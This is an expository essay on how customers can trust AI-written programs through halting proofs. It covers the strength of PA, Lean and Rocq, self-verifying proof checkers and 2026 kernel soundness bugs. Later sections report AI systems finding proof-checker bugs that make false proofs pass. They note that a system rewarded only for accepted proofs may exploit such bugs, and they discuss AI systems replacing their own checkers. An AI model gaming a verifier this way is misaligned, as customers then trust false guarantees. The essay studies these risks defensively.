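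A model of another system, ZooKeeper, had a subtler error. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by voting. When a server changes its vote, the real program overwrites the old vote, but the model kept both. A theorem about elections in the model therefore might not hold for the real program.

Having a second language model review the specifications does not catch every error. In a study of specifications for Verus, the verification tool that Claude used for the Python interpreter, models wrote specifications that accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. Models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

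Testing can narrow the gap between a formal model and a real system. If the model can run as a program, a tester can give both the same random inputs and compare the results. The Anthropic project did this for Python. On more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, the verified interpreter and the standard one gave the same result 99.95% of the time. They differed on up to several hundred programs, which OpenNET reports were known borderline cases. These tests are evidence that the two interpreters agree, but their agreement cannot be proved because the standard interpreter has no formal definition.

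Proofs about machine code avoid one version of this problem because they cover the instructions the processor executes. Philipp's proofs are about source code, which an unverified compiler translates, so a compiler bug could make the final program wrong even though the proof is right. Machine-code proofs still depend on a description of the processor. They also don't cover anything their formal model omits, which in the Anthropic project includes multithreaded programs, libraries that load at start-up, and faulty hardware.

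A verified program can still fail because of a bug in code that its proofs don't cover. The post *log who watches the watchers* describes using Claude to attack lean-zip, a compression library written and verified in Lean. Claude ran 16 fuzzing tools in parallel for about 19 hours and added 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib. More than 105 million runs produced four inputs that caused crashes. The most serious problem was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that this code was correct. Such a bug is different from one in Lean's proof checker, which could let a false theorem through.

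People therefore still have to read the specifications, even if they never read a proof. The maintainers of Verified Garbage had language models write both the code and the specifications, then reviewed the specifications by hand. Philipp proposes that standards bodies should also publish their standards in a form that a verifier can read. If the SSH standard had existed in that form, the agent's misplaced X would have produced an obligation that GNATprove could not prove, and the agent would have seen the error at once.

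## What stronger proof systems add

Most of the AI-written proofs in the previous section are in Rocq or Lean, whose axioms are much stronger than PA's. Both systems can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 and that Hercules always beats the hydra. A customer who accepts their proofs can therefore run programs that a customer who accepts only PA proofs must reject. But some programs halt even though neither Rocq nor Lean can prove it, and a customer who relies on these systems has to accept their stronger axioms.

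### What each theory proves total

Makarov (2012) notes in *Provably Total Functions of Arithmetic with Basic Terms* that one measure of a theory's strength is the set of functions it proves total.

Suppose we weaken PA by allowing induction only for properties of the form "there is a number such that …", followed by a condition that a bounded calculation can check. Freund shows that this theory proves total exactly the *primitive recursive* functions, which we can compute using only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start. For example, dividing x by repeated subtraction is primitive recursive because x passes are always enough. Induction on the number of passes proves that such a loop ends. To show that the theory proves no other functions total, Freund takes a proof that for every x there is a y and works through it line by line to build a function g such that for every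 x up to m, there is a y up to g(m). Each use of induction in the proof becomes a loop in the program for g.

PA allows induction for every property it can express. Its provably total functions are those of System T, a small programming language that Gödel published in 1958. Loops in System T also have a fixed number of passes, but a loop can build up a function instead of a number:

```
on input n:
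    f := the function that adds 1
    repeat n times:
        f := the function that takes k and applies the old f to it, k times over
    return f(n)
```

After n passes, f is the fast-growing function F_n, so this program computes F_ω, which is not primitive recursive. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) describes System T's functions as those we can define by recursion over ordinals below ε₀. These are also the functions PA can prove total, because Gödel showed how to translate a PA proof that an answer exists into a System T program that finds it.

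Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of whole numbers. According to *MacNeille completion and Buchholz' Omega rule for parameter-free second order logics* (Terui, 2018), the functions that second-order arithmetic can prove total, meaning that they give a result for every input, are exactly those that can be written in System F. System F is Jean-Yves Girard's language in which a program can take a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", as an input. *An interpretation of system F through bar recursion* (Blot, 2018) explains that second-order arithmetic can prove that each System F program halts. But because of Gödel's theorem, it cannot prove the single statement that they all halt. To show that every function it proves total can be written in System F, we again turn proofs into programs.

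ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that an interpreter for System F halts on every program. This is because the sets of whole numbers form a single set in ZFC, which lets us define which sentences of second-order arithmetic are true and prove that all its theorems are true.

### Lean and Rocq compared with set theory

Lean and Rocq are based on types instead of sets. Every object has a type, and types belong to larger types called universes. The series of universes is infinite, because a universe that belonged to itself would lead to a contradiction. *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (Werner, 1997) compares Rocq's type theory with ZFC by translating each into the other.

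Werner interpreted each type as a set, and each type of functions as the set of all functions from one set to another. A universe must then be a set large enough to contain the set of all functions between any two of its members. This requires an *inaccessible cardinal*, a size larger than that of the whole numbers that we cannot reach by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that inaccessible cardinals exist, because we can use one to construct a set that satisfies all the axioms of ZFC, and ZFC would then prove its own consistency.

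In the other direction, Werner represented a set as a type together with a function that assigns a set to each member of the type. For {a, b}, the type has two members, and the function sends one to a and the other to b. To translate all of ZFC, Werner had to add to Rocq the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false, and two versions of the axiom of choice. With these axioms, ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals can be translated into Rocq with n + 2 universes, and Rocq with n universes can be translated into ZFC with n − 1 inaccessible cardinals. Werner left open how strong Rocq's type theory is without the choice axioms, but even then it is far stronger than PA because it contains System F.

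Lean's standard axioms include choice. Mario Carneiro proved that Lean is consistent if ZFC is consistent together with the axioms "there are n inaccessible cardinals" for every natural number n. *Lean4Lean* restates this result. The converse also holds, by Werner's translation.

Equiconsistency is not enough for a customer who wants programs to halt. Bresolin and Mamino point out in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that ZFC is consistent exactly when ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is consistent, yet a proof in the second theory would hardly persuade anyone. They therefore proved the stronger result that a sentence of second-order arithmetic is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in ZFC with the axioms for inaccessible cardinals. Since "program p is total" is such a sentence, the two systems prove the same programs total.

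The proof works because the translations preserve the whole numbers. Lean's numbers correspond one to one with those of set theory, and addition and multiplication give matching results in both. Rute (2025) sketched the same argument in the online discussion *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*

Some translations would not work, because Lean can also construct a model of ZFC in which the sentence "ZFC is inconsistent" is true. The model's "whole numbers" include extra ones beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of these counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction.

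### Hercules wins in Rocq

*Hydra Battles in Coq* (Castéran, 2020) gives a machine-checked proof that Hercules always wins the hydra game. The proof uses no axioms beyond Rocq's own logic.

The proof assigns an ordinal to every hydra. A head has the ordinal 0. If the branches growing from a node have ordinals α, β and so on, the node has the ordinal ω^α + ω^β + …, with the largest terms first. The ordinal of the whole hydra is that of its root. When Hercules cuts off a head that does not grow directly from the root, the hydra grows extra copies of the damaged part. With two extra copies each time, a battle can begin like this:

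| Hydra | Heads | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| one neck with two heads | 2 | ω² |
| three necks with one head each | 3 | ω·3 |
| two necks with one head each, and three heads on the root | 5 | ω·2 + 3 |

The number of heads goes up, but the ordinal goes down on every turn. Castéran then had to prove that decreasing sequences of ordinals below ε₀ always end, which PA cannot do. In Castéran's proof, an ordinal is *accessible* if all smaller ordinals are accessible, which in effect means that every decreasing sequence from it ends. The argument has two steps:

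1. If α is accessible, then so is every ordinal whose largest term is a multiple of ω^α.
2. We can write every ordinal below ε₀ using finitely many symbols, starting from 0 and forming powers of ω. By induction on how the ordinal is written, step 1 shows that all of them are accessible.

In PA, each use of step 1 needs a property with more layers of "for every" and "there is", so no single proof covers towers of every height. In Rocq, accessibility is a single property that works at every height, so ordinary induction finishes the proof.

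Castéran also proved in Rocq that no ordinal smaller than ε₀ is enough. For any μ below ε₀, we cannot assign ordinals below μ to all hydras so that the ordinal falls on every turn. *Hydras & Co* (Castéran, Damour and colleagues, 2021) extends this result to the usual version of the game, in which the hydra grows k copies on turn k. It also proves that one battle against a hydra with only six heads lasts at least 2^(2^N) turns, where N = 2^70 − 1. A customer who accepts Rocq proofs can therefore accept a program that plays out this battle, even though it will not finish in the customer's lifetime.

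### Programs that Lean cannot prove total

We can build a consistency watcher and a diagonal program for Lean as we did for PA. If Lean is halting-sound, both halt on every input, but Lean cannot prove that either does.

We can prove both programs total by adding to ZFC the axiom that there is an inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it. But the new theory has its own watcher and diagonal program, and so does every further extension.

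Stronger theories also have hydra games that always end, though the theories cannot prove it. *Hydras for ω₁* (2015) discusses games for theories of inductive definitions, which extend PA by allowing definitions like that of accessibility. The number of moves in these games eventually exceeds every function that the theories prove total. The paper then constructs hydras modelled on proofs in set theory, which it calls "not elegant".

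Cheng reports that Harvey Friedman has devoted most of a book to concrete, ordinary mathematical statements that even ZFC cannot prove. Friedman argues that as axioms get stronger, up to and beyond ZFC, they let us prove more statements that mathematicians would find natural.

### Turning trust into an axiom

Instead of adding larger sets to a theory, we can add the assumption that the theory itself is reliable. Axioms of this kind are called reflection principles. For PA, *local reflection* consists of an axiom for each sentence φ:

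> If PA proves φ, then φ.

The consistency statement follows from the case where φ is 0 = 1. *Uniform reflection* has an axiom for each property φ:

> For every n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n).

Uniform reflection supplies the step that was missing for PA's consistency watcher. It lets us go from "for every n, PA proves that the watcher halts on n" to "the watcher halts on every n".

If we restrict φ to statements that a run halts, uniform reflection is equivalent to PA's halting-soundness. Adding this principle to PA is enough to prove that the diagonal program, Goodstein sequences and hydra battles always end.

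The consistency statement is much weaker. It lets us prove that the watcher is total, but it adds no new functions to those that PA proves total. To see why, suppose that PA with the axiom "PA is consistent" proves some program p total. Consider this program:

```
on input n:
    alternate between running p on n
        and searching for a PA proof of 0 = 1
    if p halts first, return its answer
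    if the search succeeds first, return 0
```

PA proves the new program total without the extra axiom, because p halts if PA is consistent and the search succeeds if PA is inconsistent. Since PA is in fact consistent, the search never succeeds, and the new program always returns p's answer. PA could therefore already prove p's function total.

The same argument works for any true axiom of the form "for every k, …" if a calculation can check each case. Consistency statements have this form, so adding true ones to PA, however many, won't help a customer who needs a function that PA cannot prove total, such as the length of Goodstein sequences.

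### Turing's and Feferman's sequences of theories

In his dissertation, published in 1939, Turing studied what happens when we keep adding such axioms. Stage 0 is PA. Stage 1 adds the axiom that stage 0 is consistent, stage 2 adds the axiom that stage 1 is consistent, and so on. Stage ω combines all the finite stages, stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that stage ω is consistent, and the sequence continues through the ordinals.

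A proof checker must be able to compute which axioms belong to each stage, so for a stage such as ω we have to supply a program that lists the earlier stages. This program is part of what logicians call an ordinal notation, and the same ordinal has many notations.

Turing proved that every true sentence of the purely "for every" kind is provable at some version of stage ω + 1, as *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) recounts. The proof hides the sentence in the program that lists the stages. Take the sentence "no number codes a Lean proof of 0 = 1" and this list:

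```
entry n:
    if no number up to n codes a Lean proof of 0 = 1, give stage n
    otherwise give the stage that comes right after this whole list
```

Let T be the theory that combines all the stages on the list, and let T⁺ be the next stage, which adds the axiom "T is consistent". If Lean is consistent, the list is just 0, 1, 2 and so on, so T is a version of stage ω and T⁺ is a version of stage ω + 1.

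T⁺ proves that Lean is consistent as follows. Suppose that Lean proves 0 = 1. Then T⁺ is on the list, so T contains all the axioms of T⁺, including "T is consistent". T then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem T is inconsistent. This contradicts the axiom of T⁺ that T is consistent, so Lean does not prove 0 = 1.

Turing wrote that this completeness theorem "as usual is of no value". The proof seems to establish Lean's consistency by starting from PA and adding only consistency statements, but T⁺ is a version of stage ω + 1 only if Lean is consistent, so the proof can't tell us whether it is. If Lean were inconsistent, T⁺ would be too, and a customer who accepted proofs in T⁺ would accept every program.

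In 1962, Solomon Feferman proved the stronger result that every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage if each stage adds uniform reflection for the stage before. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) calls this result mysterious and often overlooked. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) adds that a stage earlier than ω^(ω^ω + 1), which is well below ε₀, is always enough. The true sentences include "p is total" for every total program p, so every halting program has a halting proof somewhere in these sequences.

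*Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains where the strength comes from. The *ω-rule* lets us conclude that φ(n) holds for every n once we have separate proofs of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. No ordinary proof can use this rule, because the rule has infinitely many premises. Joseph Shoenfield showed that the rule is enough to prove every true sentence of arithmetic, even if a program must generate the separate proofs. Feferman imitated each use of the rule with steps of uniform reflection, using a carefully chosen ordinal notation.

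A customer cannot use Feferman's theorem to approve programs, because someone would have to know which notations are correct. No algorithm can list only correct notations and still list enough of them to cover every total program. If one could, we could go through the proofs at all the corresponding stages and list all the total programs and no others, which is impossible by the diagonal argument.

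Methods more powerful than algorithms would not be enough either. A single path through the notations can lead to every true sentence of arithmetic, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, identifying such a path is harder than identifying the true sentences.

Turing suggested using only a few specific notations. The usual notation for ordinals below ε₀, which uses sums of powers of ω, hides no extra information. With natural notations like this one, the number of steps does measure a theory's strength. *Turing-Taylor expansions for arithmetic theories* (2014) cites a result by Schmerl that PA's measure is ε₀ if we start from a suitable weak theory. But logicians have no general account of what makes a notation natural, so a customer cannot turn Turing's suggestion into a rule for a checker to apply to any notation it receives.

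### What a customer has to believe

A customer should reject a halting proof that relies on an extra axiom if the producer has shown only that the axiom cannot introduce a contradiction. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic (PA) introduces no contradiction, but the resulting system proves that a search for a contradiction in PA halts, when in fact the search runs forever.

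This theory proves that PA is inconsistent, and since it contains all of PA's axioms, it also proves that it is inconsistent itself. Adding a reflection principle, or even just the theory's own consistency statement, would therefore produce an immediate contradiction. But most false axioms don't lead to a contradiction so directly, and a customer who wants programs to halt needs some reason to think that the theory is halting-sound.

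PA's own reflection principles are fairly easy to justify. A customer who runs a program because PA proves that it halts is already relying on PA's halting-soundness, so adding it as an axiom requires no further trust. The same argument then applies to the new theory. Inaccessible cardinals are different, because trusting PA gives us no reason to believe that such enormous sets exist.

Logicians have also tried to replace doubtful assumptions with clearer ones. Gödel thought System T was more intuitive than the claim that decreasing sequences below ε₀ always end, although either is enough to prove PA consistent. Terui describes a theorem about pure logic that is equivalent to the halting-soundness of second-order arithmetic. The theorem is that we can remove the lemmas from any proof in second-order logic. A customer who accepts it can rely on second-order arithmetic's halting proofs.

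People who work with proof assistants tend to be comfortable with strong axioms. Castéran, who was used to higher-order logic, found the restriction to PA "quite unnatural". Bresolin and Mamino argue that a mathematician who accepts ZFC and the inaccessible cardinals should also believe any statement about whole numbers that Lean proves. They suggest translating such proofs into set theory so that a different proof assistant could check them. This would protect the customer against mistakes in Lean's checker, but not against a false axiom that both systems share.

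The customer can also use Rocq's *Print Assumptions* command to list the axioms a particular proof depends on. The command does not list the universes, which are part of the logic, so a short list does not mean that the proof would work in PA.

Most of the AI-written software in the previous section halts for reasons that PA can prove, so it would still halt even if inaccessible cardinals turned out to be contradictory. But an AI system that found the contradiction could use it to certify any new program, even one that never halts. A customer who doesn't need a program like the hydra can reduce this risk by asking for a proof in a weaker theory.

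## Whether a proof checker can be proved correct

Whichever axioms a customer chooses, the customer relies on a program to apply them. If the proof checker has a fault, a false theorem can pass however good the axioms are. It is natural to ask for a proof of the checker too. What such a proof can establish depends on which of two claims it is about:

- The checker is *faithful*: whenever it accepts a text as a proof of a sentence, the sentence follows from the axioms by the rules.
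- The theory is *sound*: its theorems are true.

Together, these claims imply that whatever the checker accepts is true. The first is about a program, and PA can prove it for a simple checker that reads a PA proof line by line. A theory cannot prove the second claim about itself, and Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows how little of it the theory can prove.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that contains PA and has checkable proofs. Löb's theorem is:

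> If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

We can derive it from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Let T′ be T with the added axiom "φ is false".
2. T′ proves that φ is false, so it also proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T′ were inconsistent, T could prove φ by contradiction. T′ can carry out this argument, so by step 2 it proves that T′ is consistent.
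4. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

If T is consistent, it cannot prove that everything its checker accepts is true. Such a proof would cover the case "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem T would then prove 0 = 1. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gets the same result directly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because this case amounts to the statement that T is consistent.

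Löb's theorem also applies to true sentences. PA cannot prove that the Goodstein program is total, so it cannot even prove "if PA proves that the Goodstein program is total, then the program is total". In general, PA can prove that its checker is right about a sentence only if PA can prove the sentence itself.

Developers of proof assistants run into this when they try to make proofs faster. They would like a function inside Rocq that takes the code of any Rocq proof and returns what the proof establishes. Because every function in Rocq halts, this one would show that whatever Rocq proves is true. *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine* (2023) points out that such a function would make it possible to prove a falsehood. The paper suggests building a new function for each proof, covering only the universes that proof needs.

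### Rocq's checker, verified in Rocq

A checker for PA only has to compare lines of text, but Rocq's kernel also has to run programs. To check a proof that 17 · 23 = 391, it can multiply 17 by 23 and compare the result with 391. In general, it treats two expressions as equal if they reduce, step by step, to the same final form. If some reduction went on for ever, the kernel could hang. Specialists believe that every reduction in Rocq's theory ends, a property called *normalisation*.

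If Rocq is consistent, it cannot prove normalisation, which means that every well-typed expression reduces to a final form. Proofs in Rocq are expressions, so if normalisation holds, a proof of a falsehood would reduce to a final form. Checking each possible form shows that the rules allow none for such a proof. Normalisation therefore implies that Rocq is consistent, which a consistent Rocq cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem. We can also give the kernel a check that it can complete only by reducing a chosen expression, so a proof that the kernel always halts would establish consistency in the same way.

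Rocq's checker is therefore a practical example of a program that its users believe halts on every input, although Rocq cannot prove that it does. Nobody designed the checker to make this unprovable, and people run it every day.

Rocq cannot prove the general statement that its checker halts on all proofs. However, *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine* reports folklore that Rocq with at most four extra universes can prove normalisation for Rocq with n universes. At least one extra universe is necessary even to prove consistency, according to *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021). If the folklore is right, then for each number n, Rocq can prove that its checker halts on all proofs with at most n universes. Every proof uses finitely many universes, so one of these theorems covers it. Similarly, for each ordinal below ε₀, PA can prove that every decreasing sequence starting there ends, but it cannot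 prove this for all of those ordinals at once.

The MetaRocq project, formerly MetaCoq, wrote a checker for Rocq in Rocq and verified it there. *Coq Coq Correct!* presents the first version, which leaves out Rocq's module system and one feature of its universes. It proves that the checker is faithful to a formal definition of Rocq's type theory. The proof assumes some properties of that theory, and *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) names normalisation as one of them. Rocq only accepts functions that halt, so it would reject the checker without this assumption. MetaRocq also assumed, without proof, that the test Rocq uses to decide whether to allow a recursive definition is sound. *Lean4Lean* notes that this test has caused soundness bugs.

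The project later proved that its checker is also complete, meaning it rejects nothing the theory allows. A customer who accepts the assumptions therefore gets a checker that always halts with the right verdict. Relying on the theory is better than relying on the code, because the theory is more trustworthy. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) describes the theory as very stable and reliable, but reports that developers have found about one critical bug a year in Rocq.

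The assumption is unnecessary for smaller theories. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* cites a Rocq proof that every reduction in the Calculus of Constructions terminates. This theory is an ancestor of Rocq's and has no built-in data types such as the whole numbers.

### HOL Light and Candle

HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, or HOL, and its kernel has only about 400 lines. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this kernel. Since HOL cannot prove its own consistency, Harrison changed the axioms on one side and obtained two theorems:

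| Logic proved consistent | Logic used for the proof | Model of the individuals |
|---|---|---|
| HOL without the axiom of infinity | HOL | a finite set |
| HOL | HOL with an axiom that a larger set exists | the whole numbers |

HOL builds all its types from truth values and "individuals" by forming types of functions. If there are finitely many individuals, every type is finite, and any infinite set is large enough to contain every type. The axiom of infinity says there are infinitely many individuals, so the types include sets of numbers, sets of such sets, and so on. A model then needs a set larger than all of these, and HOL cannot prove that one exists. ZFC can, so Harrison's extra axiom is much weaker than assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

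The theorem without the axiom of infinity covers a logic too weak for most mathematics, but it is still useful for catching bugs. Harrison found that almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems involved renaming variables. For example, "for every x there is a y different from x" is true of the whole numbers, but a program that carelessly substitutes y for x produces "there is a y different from y", which is false. A bug like this leads to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so a proof about either version of the kernel would expose it.

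Harrison's model left out the rules for introducing definitions. It also represented the kernel's code as mathematical functions, which always have a value, so the proof did not show that the code halts.

An obvious objection to verifying HOL Light in HOL Light is that a bug might have let through a faulty proof of correctness. Harrison replied that a bug nobody had seen elsewhere would be unlikely to appear in just this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs for checking in Isabelle, which implements a similar logic in a very different way.

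Candle, a later version of HOL Light, comes with a proof about its machine code. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the developers proved that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. They did this in HOL4, another proof assistant for the same logic, so they also needed an assumption from outside that logic. Fallenstein and Kumar explain that the account of HOL inside HOL4 on which the proof relies, which Kumar helped to write, assumes a universe of sets obeying axioms of set theory. A customer who uses Candle therefore has to trust this assumption and HOL4, but not Candle's code.

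### Why Lean's checker needs a limit

Lean's kernel also compares expressions by reducing them, but in Lean some reductions never end. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand constructed an example in 2020, and *Lean4Lean* shows that it can affect ordinary equality checks. Equality under Lean's rules is undecidable, so no program can always determine whether two expressions are equal. Lean's kernel uses a test that never accepts unequal expressions as equal but sometimes rejects equal ones.

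Lean4Lean is a second checker for Lean that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. It stops with an error if its main functions call one another more than 1,000 levels deep. This limit is enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Since version 4.33.0, released in August 2026, Lean's official kernel has also used a fixed depth limit. Its earlier limit depended on the memory available, so the same proof could pass on one computer and fail on another.

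With the limit, Lean can prove that Lean4Lean's checker always halts, because each nested call lowers a whole number that starts at 1,000. Rocq cannot prove that its own checker always halts. The limit makes Lean reject some correct proofs, though an author can often get such a proof accepted by writing out more of the intermediate steps. Lean still cannot prove that its own theorems are true.

Lean4Lean also aims to prove that its checker is faithful to Lean's type theory. By 2026 Carneiro had proved this for parts of the kernel, and *Lean4Lean* reports that the work had exposed one soundness bug. The work also exposed a mistake in Carneiro's earlier pen-and-paper proof that each expression has essentially one type. That statement is now a conjecture. The proof that the checker is faithful depends on it, but Lean's consistency proof does not.

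### Verifiers that replace themselves

An AI system that rewrites its own software could also rewrite the checker that approves its changes. If each checker must approve the next, we need to know what each approval establishes.

Fallenstein and Kumar describe a rule in the proof assistant Milawa that lets a user replace the whole checker, given a proof that every sentence provable with the new checker was already provable with the old one. The old checker can verify such a proof because the proof only compares the two checkers and does not claim that either is correct. Each replacement is as trustworthy as the original and may be much faster. But after any number of replacements, the system can prove only what it could prove at the start.

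Fallenstein and Kumar consider a more permissive rule. For example, an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file might install any update proved to be safe, including updates to its checker and its rules for installing further updates. To prove the first version safe, we must show that if the checker accepts a proof that an update is safe, then the update is safe. By Löb's theorem, the checker's own theory cannot prove this in general.

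A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound, but an update's proof of safety must then be in the weaker theory. If the update is to approve further updates, their proofs must be in a still weaker theory, and eventually no weaker theory is left.

Fallenstein and Kumar get round this by counting. Let A(n) say that there are n inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. They show in HOL4 that if A(n + 1) is true, we can trust whatever HOL proves from A(n). The operating system then requires every update v to come with a proof of this sentence:

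> For every n, if A(n) is true, then v stays safe through n further updates.

Suppose A(n + 1) is true and the first version installs v. The proof about v used only A(n), so we can trust it, and v stays safe through n further updates. The first version therefore stays safe through n + 1 updates. This proves a sentence of the required form about the first version, and v can use the same argument about its own successors. Each update reduces both the number of cardinals needed and the number of updates left by one.

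To conclude that the system stays safe forever, we need A(n) for every n. HOL cannot prove this, but it follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger axiom that set theorists sometimes study. The customer must therefore accept, before the first update, that there is an endless supply of larger sets. A customer who won't accept this can use Milawa's rule instead, or have people decide whether to trust each new checker. Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-replacing system to future work.

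### Kernel bugs in 2026

In 2026, people using AI systems found many ways to make proof checkers accept falsehoods, and the causes were ordinary programming mistakes.

The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. This would mean that a very short program halts on every positive input. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a bug in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a false statement. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, writes that the developers had a fix within an hour of the report. They released it in version 4.32.2.

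The kernel had failed to check one part of certain data type definitions. De Moura, who created Lean, stresses that the mistake was in the program, not in Lean's theory. In other words, the checker was not faithful, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent us from proving that a checker is faithful. Carneiro's verification had not yet reached this part of the kernel, but De Moura expects that finishing it would have exposed the bug.

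People found other bugs before and after this one. Version 4.32.1, released on July 22, had fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Lean (2026) described three more ways to prove a falsehood, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. People working with Claude found seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq in 2026. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes de Moura as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

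One of the September bugs involved Lean's incomplete equality test, which may find that a equals b and that b equals c but fail to find that a equals c. The kernel combined earlier results as if this could not happen, so the result of a new test could depend on which tests it had already run. Undecidable equality made the kernel harder to write correctly, but storing the results in a simpler way fixed the bug.

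These bugs matter little to people who write their own proofs in good faith, because the false proofs needed deliberately unusual input. They are a greater risk to a customer who accepts code and proofs from an AI system. If training or instructions reward the system only for getting proofs accepted, exploiting a bug in the checker is one way to succeed.

### Checking the proof again

Lean allows a proof file to contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, which can interfere with a kernel running in the same process. Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator, which checks possibly dishonest proofs separately. Separate checking was enough to stop false proofs based on Hulin's bug, but not the Collatz proof, because the kernel made the same mistake when it ran on its own.

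A customer can also use a checker that someone else has written. The main one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the language Rust. Its record against the bugs that led to false proofs in July and September is mixed:

| Fix released | Fault in Lean | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | unchecked part of some data type definitions | yes, because of an unrelated bug of its own |
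| September 14 | wrongly combined answers about equality | no |
| September 14 | incomplete test of whether a type is a proposition | yes |
| September 14 | counter overflow in Lean's runtime | no, as it does not use that runtime |

Kumar's proof got past nanoda only in a version that was a week out of date. Another programmer had reported the nanoda bug shortly before. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. If an author can look for faults in both checkers a customer uses, they provide less protection than if they failed at random. Checkers can also share a fault. Lean4Lean had the July bug too, because Carneiro had closely followed the official kernel's treatment of data types.

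Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worth the effort. Paulson, who works on Isabelle, knew of no case where one had caught an error that the kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further mistakes that Selsam had found in Lean's kernel by then, and it also caught some of the September ones. This weakens Paulson's objection, although nanoda caught false proofs that researchers had built to test the checkers, not errors in someone's work.

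Paulson prefers to put less into the kernel. Lean and Rocq build in general rules for data types or recursive functions, and several of their bugs were in those rules. Isabelle and the HOL systems derive data types and recursive functions from a few simple axioms, so a mistake in the derivation can make a definition fail but cannot introduce a contradiction. The derivations are laborious, but for customers who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, and calls Candle "the ultimate".

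Lean's developers have chosen to add more checkers. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) reports that by December the public version of comparator was running six kernel checks on each proof. Karazoupis submitted a theorem that looked like Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The theorem used subtraction in which negative results become 0, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checks correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem as written was true.

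A customer therefore also needs to audit the axioms and definitions. Lean, like Rocq, can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which exposes an author who has assumed the result. The list did not help against the July bug, which Brossard used to prove 0 = 1. Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms.

Auditing definitions can take much longer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the company Axiom's machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. The post also examines about 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did.

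## Languages in which every program halts

A customer can avoid asking for halting proofs by accepting only programs written in a *total language*, whose rules allow only programs that halt. The checker then just has to confirm that a program follows the rules. Veldhuizen shows in *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* that every total language excludes some halting programs that a general-purpose language can express.

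We can compare different rules by applying them to Ackermann's function:

```
ack(0, n)         = n + 1
ack(m + 1, 0)     = ack(m, 1)
ack(m + 1, n + 1) = ack(m, ack(m + 1, n))
```

The value of ack(m, n) grows quickly as m increases. ack(2, n) is 2n + 3, ack(3, n) is 2^(n+3) − 3, and ack(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. The function halts on every input, but this isn't obvious from the last line, where the inner call can return a huge number that the outer call then takes as an argument.

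### Bounded loops

Meyer and Ritchie (1967), in *The complexity of loop programs*, studied a language that can copy a number, set it to 0, add 1 to it, or repeat a block of instructions. The instruction "LOOP X" repeats the block as many times as the value of X when the loop starts, even if the block changes X. Every program therefore halts. This one computes 2 to the power X:

```
A = 0
A = A + 1
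LOOP X
    LOOP A
        A = A + 1
    END
END
```

The inner loop doubles A, and the outer loop does this X times. If X is 100, a computer running a billion billion steps per second needs about 40,000 years to finish, even though the program is guaranteed to halt.

These programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. Meyer and Ritchie bounded their running times using a sequence of functions in which f₁(x) is 2x, f₂(x) is 2^x (both for x above 0), and f₃(x) is a tower of x twos. If a program has k instructions and its loops are nested n deep, its running time is at most fₙ applied k times. Ackermann's function eventually outgrows each of these bounds, so no program in this language computes it.

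Meyer and Ritchie remarked that a program whose running time has no bound smaller than f₇ "might just as well contain an infinite loop". On inputs larger than 2, it would not finish within the lifetime of the Milky Way. They also proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a program with loops nested three or more deep runs much faster than expected from its nesting depth.

### Structural recursion

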